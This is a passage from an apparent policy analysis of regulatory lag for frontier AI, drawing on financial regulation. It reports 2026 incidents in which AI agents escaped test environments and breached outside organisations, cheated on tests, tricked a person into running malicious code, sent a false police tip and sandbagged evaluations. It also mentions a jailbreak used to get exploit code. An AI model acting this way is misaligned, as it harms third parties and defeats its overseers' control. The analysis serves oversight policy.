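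Putting the rules into effect causes the second-longest delay overall, and in some states the longest. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, but New York allowed about a year. Illinois gives developers almost 18 months before its audit requirement begins. At OpenAI's earlier pace, one company could release four or five major models in that time. The European Commission could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until nearly 26 months after the act's adoption.

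Developers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies replace AI models much faster than long-dated swaps expire, so a rule that covers only new models soon applies to most models in use. The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't withdraw downloaded copies, which people may keep using long after a newer version appears.

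## Would reporting and audits let AI regulators notice risks sooner?

AI regulators would learn of some risks sooner if developers had to report them, but developers cannot report what they have not noticed. This limit mattered in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer) left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Most of the delay came before the developers understood what their agents were doing.

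### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems and shut it out. It could tell that the intruder was an AI agent but not whose model the agent was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, and that they had been undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability. By the time OpenAI realised this, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

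OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that staff took weeks to notice that the agents had begun swapping notes on how to cheat in their tests. In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between the agents in late May, but nobody escalated it.

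Anthropic started checking its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found that its models had reached three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a later case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

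| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July, with signs in late May | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's agents at three organisations | From April | After 23 July | By 31 July |
| Anthropic's false police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Anthropic took two to three months to detect its incidents and then no more than about two weeks to disclose them. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so even a rule requiring instant reports would have removed only a small part of the delay. A duty to keep records of what agents do and review them promptly would address the delay in detection.

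These cases may not be typical, because they come mostly from companies that chose to disclose them. Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that other developers' silence does not prove they have had no incidents. Mandatory reporting would help most when a developer knows about an incident and would rather not disclose it.

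Governments can also test models themselves, so they don't have to wait for companies to report problems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its own tests. In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

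### What today's laws require developers to report

A regulator could ask for five kinds of information, most of them on a regular schedule. Today's laws cover each of them only in part:

| Information | What the laws do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU and state laws use it to decide which models they cover | No regular reports to a US agency since Trump revoked Biden's order |
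| Capability test results | The EU requires testing; California requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments | Developers largely choose their own tests |
| Models used only inside the company | California requires regular summaries of risk assessments | No minimum standard for the assessments |
| Security breaches | The states require a report if a stolen model leads to injury or death | Thefts that have not yet hurt anyone |
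| Incidents | The EU and the states require reports of serious ones | In the states, most incidents without physical injury, and near-misses |

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, and their definition probably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The breach injured nobody, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the breach arguably involved deception and fell outside any test designed to provoke it. But they think the limited damage would make it hard to prove a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the category also requires.

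California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed that the law did not apply. One of its officials told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED blames the law's exclusion of safety tests. But that exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so removing the exclusion might not have made the law apply.

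The definition is also somewhat circular, because a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely before it knows whether it must report, although reports are meant to help answer such questions. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, as the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) indicates. A federal bill introduced in July would leave a wider gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach happened during a structured test.

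Reports on internal models matter because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California's law requires safety frameworks to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, according to the law's text as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

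The word "any" weakens the reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if its reporting duty depends on risk assessments that have no minimum standard. The EU's law is weaker here because it largely leaves out tools that a developer never intends to sell.

### Mehta's reporting pipeline

A report achieves little if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a pipeline for models that developers use internally:

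1. Finders send reports on a standard form. They include developers' own test teams, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. They report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security compromises such as theft, and hidden faults such as backdoors. The form asks where the model is in use, what evidence there is and how well the developer has secured the model.
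2. A coordinator sorts the reports by severity. It considers how far the damage could spread, whether anyone has confirmed a compromise, and whether other developers have reported something similar.
3. Teams assigned in advance respond. One handles cyberattacks, one biological and chemical threats, one loss of control, and one theft and sabotage. Each has a plan ready, such as cutting a model off from the network, and can take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

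The coordinator could see patterns that no single developer can. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of two companies' models, each company sees only a fault in its own product, much as each of Archegos's banks saw only its own contracts with the fund. The teams would be independent of the developers whose reports they handle, although developers' staff could take turns serving on the teams if they stood aside from their own company's cases.

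The events of 2026 provide a rough test. If OpenAI's team had filed a report in late May, the coordinator could have warned other developers, and Anthropic might have checked its records about eight weeks sooner. But nobody escalated the warning even inside OpenAI, so probably nobody would have sent it to the government. A form that listed unauthorised communication between agents as reportable might have helped, because staff would not have needed to judge how important it was.

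Mehta has not tested the pipeline and proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. The agencies Mehta suggests as coordinators, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and its AI testing centre, have no power to demand such reports. Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the coordinator to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. Mehta's suggested protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, and a form that leaves out the models themselves and users' data.

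### The federal early-warning system

The system that Emil Michael is to build for the White House task force resembles the start of this pipeline. It should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Michael still has to decide how officials will sort the warnings and who will respond to them. Mehta would also take reports from independent researchers, who could report problems that a developer did not. The task force has no statutory authority, Stan reports, so it would depend on developers' cooperation or on other agencies' powers.

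In mid-October, three federal agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance that supplies some of what is missing. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, so it would appear to cover the Hugging Face breach. The guidance also defines near-misses and gives developers channels for reporting them.

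As Hoefer describes the guidance, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause of an incident. Unlike a reporting deadline, those steps could shorten the delay before a developer notices an incident, but they are voluntary.

### What trade reporting suggests

After 2012, US regulators received swap data that they could not add up, partly because firms reported the same facts in different formats. AI incident reports could also be hard to add up, because a regulator could count some cases as one incident or as many. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. In another case, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a government website, which led to 20 incomplete visa applications.

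Regulators also need to know how thoroughly a developer searched for incidents. Anthropic found its first three in a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs. A developer whose agents failed at the same rate but who reviewed only 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of finding no incidents, and would then look safer because it had checked less. Casar complained that Anthropic had not explained which models, tests and dates its review covered. A useful reporting form would require those details, but the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

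European regulators ask both parties to a swap to report it so that they can match the two accounts. An AI regulator could similarly take reports from victims as well as developers. In July, Hugging Face had a record of the intrusion and OpenAI had records of its agents, and a coordinator with both might have connected them sooner. A shared code for each model would make matching reports easier, as the legal entity identifier does for firms, although an agent that has escaped its controls may not carry the code.

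Because there are only a few frontier developers, a small team should be able to read every serious incident report, which would be impossible with swap trades. But the team would need people who understand the models, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that many states have such staff. They also criticise some state laws for limiting the sharing of what developers report about internal models. The London Metal Exchange had a similar problem in 2022, when reports on private nickel contracts went to a regulator but not to the exchange, which had to manage the market.

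California's emergency office reports to the governor and legislature but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the statute as published by CounselStack. This makes sense for a public summary, but lawmakers may need the technical details to judge whether the law is working. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how to sort this information is one of the main decisions ahead.

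Incident reports also carry a legal risk that trade reports mostly do not. A candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as a safety researcher. Developers that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. This would encourage candour, but regulators could no longer match a developer's report with a victim's. Trade repositories offer a compromise, since they give regulators the parties' names but withhold them from the public.

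### Capability has no agreed unit

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. To notice a danger earlier, a regulator needs to know what a model can do, and no agreed unit exists for measuring that. Swap payments are in money, and one party's gain is the other's loss, so a false report can show up as a mismatch. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no comparable accounting rule for an auditor to check. Training compute is easy to count but is only a rough guide to capability.

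Test scores depend heavily on the conditions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Two developers with equally capable models could truthfully report scores of 20% and 89%. Better tools, more computing time or switching off safeguards can also raise the score. OpenAI switched off safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

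A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but is not releasing it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping the framework secret makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test, but states and outside researchers may be measuring something different as a result.

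Even a standard test may mislead if the model recognises it. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A low score could then mean that the model is weak or that it deliberately underperformed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model worked out that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but went ahead after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. Tests can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Records of how developers' own staff use a model would be a valuable check, because they show it doing real work.

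### Can outside auditors fill the gap?

Outside auditors could at least check whether developers' reports are accurate. California's law, SB 53, provides no systematic way to check them and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual audits, delayed until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly analysis. The final law dropped this requirement.

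Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models, and to interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit in 2027 might therefore catch careless mistakes, but it could not guarantee that a developer was hiding nothing.

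Two investigations involving METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, show how much outside reviewers depend on the access a company gives them. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They reported that, apart from the removals they noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

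noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the researchers took no payment from OpenAI. They produced figures that had not been public, including how many agents took part. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. So they could not investigate why the warning in late May led to no action, which is the most important question for regulatory delay. Taking no payment did not give the researchers control over the scope, so a law on audits should set the scope itself.

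An auditor that is paid by the developers it audits, and has only a few possible clients, has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Illinois bars fees that depend on an audit's findings, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. A regulator could also collect the fees from developers and assign the auditors.

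Auditors need accepted standards as well. In the 1990s, the auditors of the Derivatives Policy Group's risk models gave no opinion on them because their profession had no criteria for doing so. AI auditors face a similar lack of criteria for assessing capability.

Wider access also adds risk, because each additional test environment is another place from which an agent might escape. OpenAI is reviewing how it works with outside testers, including when it allows internet access or reduced safeguards, after incidents in their test environments.

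Audits alone are also too infrequent to give early warning. Illinois requires an audit once a year, but Brundage and colleagues say that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company could release three major models between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring and additional reviews after releases and serious incidents.

Even an annual audit could test how quickly a developer notices trouble. An auditor could stage a harmless breach and time the response. Mehta proposes similar exercises to measure how long it takes to sort a report and contain the damage. The cleanup of credit derivatives paperwork in 2005 worked partly because supervisors could count the unconfirmed trades. AI regulators could just as easily count the days a developer takes to detect a breach, without an agreed unit of capability.

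## Would automatic triggers, pre-approval or emergency powers speed up action on AI?

Learning of a danger sooner helps only if someone has the power to respond, and in the United States getting that power usually takes a new law. Lawmakers can shorten the wait by deciding in advance what should happen. They could write requirements that tighten automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set level, make developers get approval before releasing a model, or let an agency stop a product immediately in an emergency. Financial regulators have used all three tools, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

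### Laws that tighten automatically

*Legislating for the Future*, a 2025 paper by law professors Gould and Van Loo, argues that Congress tends to do too little about future risks. A rule against a future crisis costs a few large firms money now, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against it. Everyone shares the benefit, but it comes years later, and nobody can prove which crisis the rule prevented. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Dodd-Frank got exactly 60, even though it followed a financial crisis and the Democrats had an unusually large majority.

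Laws that do pass tend to weaken over time. Dodd-Frank put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter oversight. In 2018, after heavy lobbying by mid-sized banks, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had backed the change, failed in 2023 with assets between the two thresholds. Gould and Van Loo attribute the failures partly to weak oversight and low capital. The 2018 law was not solely responsible, because the Federal Reserve could still impose stricter rules on banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and both banks exceeded that amount.

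Officials can reverse their own decisions even more easily. Dodd-Frank lets a council of regulators place large financial firms other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated AIG in 2013 and released it in 2017. It tightened its approach to designation in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of that change, as Mehta points out.

Gould and Van Loo therefore advise Congress to write each law as if later Congresses and agencies will do nothing. They say each law should give agencies broad powers over unforeseen dangers and set minimum requirements that agencies can raise but not lower. It should also use automatic triggers. For example, a 1991 law restricts a bank's growth when its capital falls too low, whether or not officials want to step in. Triggers can also help lawmakers agree, because those who disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment might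 still agree on what to do if unemployment passes a certain level.

Another of their tools is a default rule that takes effect if an agency is late in writing its own. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency kept missing deadlines for rules on hazardous waste, partly because companies slowed it down with lawsuits. Congress then wrote strict default rules that would apply if the agency was late. Because delay now hurt the companies, they sued less, and the agency met its deadlines. A default rule might have helped with swaps too. The SEC's reporting rules for security-based swaps took more than 11 years to come into operation. Dodd-Frank could have applied the CFTC's reporting rules to those swaps until the SEC finished its own. A federal AI law could similarly apply the strictest state requirements nationwide until an agency wrote replacements.

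Automatic triggers, pre-approval and emergency powers protect a law better from neglect than from lobbying. Dodd-Frank had an automatic trigger that put banks under stricter rules once they grew past $50 billion, but Congress later raised the threshold.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in work quoted by Gould and Van Loo that legislators in a crisis adopt "off-the-rack" solutions, which advocates had already prepared and which often do not fit the problem. She wants laws passed in a crisis to expire unless Congress renews them. In a 2024 paper, she found that financial laws passed after crises contain significantly more regulation than other financial laws, though the difference varies from crisis to crisis. This finding does not show that the additional regulation is bad.

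Gould and Van Loo reply that an excessive rule is easier to fix than a weak one, because the firms that pay for it will lobby for its repeal. But large AI developers might support an excessive rule if their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow it. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider such a rule. However, Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, so it could easily fail to renew one, and developers would then have no federal duties. Mandatory reviews would be less risky than automatic expiry.

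### What an AI trigger could measure

Margin works well as an automatic requirement because it rises with measured price risk. The American frontier laws instead use a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which becomes a worse proxy for capability as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. The 2027 model would escape the rules even if the same capabilities had justified them a year earlier. Developers can also save compute through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers.

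A compute threshold also ignores how people use a model. Mehta proposes a score that takes this into account:

score = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act independently to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the most widely used model.

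Mehta's example is Model X, a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a system that supplies code to the company's products, so its reach is 0.15. The score is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

However, the developer has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta's rule uses these upper estimates, which raise the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts Model X in the strictest tier, which in this example starts at 5 × 10²⁵. If the developer disclosed enough to lower the upper estimates to 0.75 and 0.20, the score would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave that tier.

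Here is how Model X compares with two other hypothetical models:

| Model | Compute | Autonomy | Reach | Score | Above 10²⁶ operations? | In the strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, a research agent | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Y, a popular agent that was cheaper to train | 8 × 10²⁵ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Z, a chatbot with few tools and few users | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

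The American compute threshold misses Model Y, although its score is slightly higher than Model X's.

Mehta combines this score with two others. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access. Model X's testers logged 1,680 hours, but 1,200 of these were by the developer's staff, and the weighted total is 588, below the strictest tier's minimum of 1,000. The other score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would then have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

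The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the score also has problems that better numbers would not solve. Mehta does not explain how to adjust "effective" compute for more efficient training. If Model Y's developer gets twice as much capability from each operation, its compute should perhaps count as 1.6 × 10²⁶. But to make this adjustment, a regulator would need to know the developer's training methods, which are valuable secrets.

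Measuring autonomy against the industry leader is also risky. If a new system is twice as autonomous as the previous leader, every other model's autonomy rating halves, and so does its score. An older model could therefore leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer, because a rival had released something more dangerous. Mehta nonetheless sees it as an advantage that the scale moves with the industry.

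A model's reach is hardest to judge when it matters most. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment that OpenAI expected to contain them, so their reach would have looked close to zero. For this reason, Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models. But with a minimum of 0.05, even a fully autonomous model with Model X's compute would score only 1.5 × 10²⁵, well below the strictest tier.

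Developers could also choose favourable assumptions, as banks have done when using their own models to calculate how much capital they need. International bank rules now limit how far those models can lower the requirement. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests a similar floor for AI scores, based on standard tables for autonomy and reach.

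Mehta's system would also be only partly automatic. Its requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry were advancing quickly, but a government coordinator would make the final decision and explain it publicly. Gould and Van Loo criticise this kind of discretion in Dodd-Frank, which says only that regulators "shall seek" to raise banks' capital requirements in good times. They would prefer a formula. For AI, leaving the final decision to an official seems right until someone finds a formula that is hard to game, although officials could still fail to act.

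A trigger based on events would need fewer measurements. For example, a law could require an independent investigation within 30 days whenever a developer's agent enters another organisation's systems without permission. This would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026, regardless of the models' compute or test scores. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for break-ins, so it would work only alongside a duty to keep and review records.

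### Approval before release

From 1974 the CFTC had to approve each new futures contract before an exchange could list it, and the exchange had to show that the contract served an economic purpose. The 2000 act let exchanges certify for themselves that a contract complied with the law and start trading it as soon as the next business day. On 1 December 2017, for example, two Chicago exchanges certified bitcoin futures, and one of the exchanges began trading them nine days later. The CFTC had discussed the contracts with the exchanges beforehand but did not have to approve them.

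Pre-approval gives a company a reason to supply information quickly, because it loses sales while it waits for the regulator's decision. If the company can launch first, the public is exposed to the product's risks until the regulator acts. Pre-approval can therefore remove regulatory lag for the products it covers, but it also holds back useful ones.

The CFTC reviewed futures traded on exchanges, but the private swap market grew without such review. In 2013 Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed closing this gap with an agency that would approve financial products much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The agency would judge whether people were likely to use a product more for insurance than for gambling. An interest rate swap for companies with floating-rate loans should pass this test, but a credit default swap sold mainly to people who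 do not own the debt should fail.

It is hard to find an equally simple test for a general-purpose AI model. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and its developer cannot know in advance which group will use it more. An agency would have to judge the worst harm a model could plausibly cause and how well its safeguards would prevent that harm. The tests for this are still unreliable, as the previous section explained.

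Unlike licensing, the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models would let a release go ahead unless the government objects. This burdens developers less, but the government has to find the danger in time. Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test their models, according to Stan. Without such testing, the government would have little basis for blocking a model. The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

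A form of pre-approval already exists, though no law requires it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic surveillance for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Informal review can start at once and adapt quickly. But outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies equally, and a company that objects may have no formal decision to challenge.

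Even a strict approval law might not cover models that developers use only internally, such as OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack. To cover them, the law would have to require approval before a developer gives a model access to tools or the internet, which would involve the government in everyday research.

### Emergency powers

An emergency power lets officials act before they have finished writing a rule. Three cases show how much the legal basis and speed can vary:

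| Action | Legal basis | When it took effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on selling binary options to small investors, 2018 | A specific power to ban financial products temporarily | Six months after regulators got the power | One year |
| US controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export control law, applied to AI models in a new way | Within hours | 18 days |
| US request to pause cryptography research, 2026 | None, because it was a request | Months after companies first told officials of their progress | Reportedly still in place in early December |

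Since January 2018, EU law has let ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, ban or restrict a financial product that seriously threatens investors or markets, but only if existing rules do not deal with the threat and national regulators have not done enough. ESMA announced a ban on binary options that March, and it took effect in July. A binary option is much like a bet, paying a fixed sum if a price passes a certain level and nothing otherwise. ESMA also limited how much small investors could borrow to trade contracts for difference, another way of betting on prices, after national regulators found that 74% to 89% of these investors' accounts lost money.

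Each of these measures expired after three months unless ESMA reviewed and renewed it. The process was slow for an emergency, and small investors had been losing money for years before 2018. But the temporary ban protected them while national regulators wrote permanent rules, and ESMA let its own measures lapse in mid-2019.

The American controls on Anthropic's models were much faster. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

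On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such letters take effect immediately and avoid the usual public comment on a new rule. According to Just Security, Commerce had often sent them to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China.

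It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But under the same regulations, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

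In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A short emergency order can achieve its purpose before a court rules on whether it was legal.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, cutting off Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use the other models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check.

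The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. The government may therefore have got more from 18 days of controls than from its earlier request. The new filter seems to have improved safety somewhat, although Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, argues that the shutdown did not improve it at all. The filter's benefit was probably small if weaker models could do the same thing.

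The case also shows how officials could abuse this power. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials had received a specific warning about Fable 5, so their motive may not have been political. But without a published standard, nobody could tell whether they would have treated another company the same way. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also raises the concern that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies.

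The pause in cryptography research had an even weaker legal basis. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, relies on two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused it, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had.

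A request can work when companies share the government's concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. But a request does not bind a company that disagrees, and it does nothing about foreign developers. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings. The Jerusalem Post reports that it is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

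The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American ones and so might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret. In this case it warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which counts against that suspicion. But the pause itself stayed secret for months, and during that time nobody outside could judge whether it was necessary or was slowing work on better encryption.

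Congress could give an agency an explicit power to suspend a model, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed days before the June letter. Amodei also wanted independent assessments of the danger and protection against political favouritism. The EU's product bans are a partial precedent, because ESMA had to meet conditions set in law and review its decision every three months. A three-month review would not have affected the Fable 5 controls, which ended after 18 days. A published test for when a bypass is serious enough to justify suspension would have mattered more, as would a duty to apply that test to every model with the same weakness.

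## Would a supervised industry body write AI rules faster?

Suspending a model can deal with one danger, but developers still need rules for the next model, and someone has to keep those rules up to date. In 2026 several people in industry and government proposed giving this job to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

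### How brokers regulate one another

Most of the proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Mark Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the SEC. FINRA can fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the business. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

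A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules.

The National Futures Association does similar work for derivatives firms under the CFTC. Congress has also set up supervised industry bodies for the electricity grid and horse racing.

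### What became of the 2026 proposals

Thomas, a Harvard law student at the time, proposed an SRO for AI in April. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea in June. Google's version would start with annual audits of whether each developer follows its own safety framework. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, let the company respond before they finished the report, and send it confidentially to the new body. Auditors limited in this way could easily have missed the warning that OpenAI's staff failed to escalate in May 2026.

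In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that the body should be running by the end of the year.

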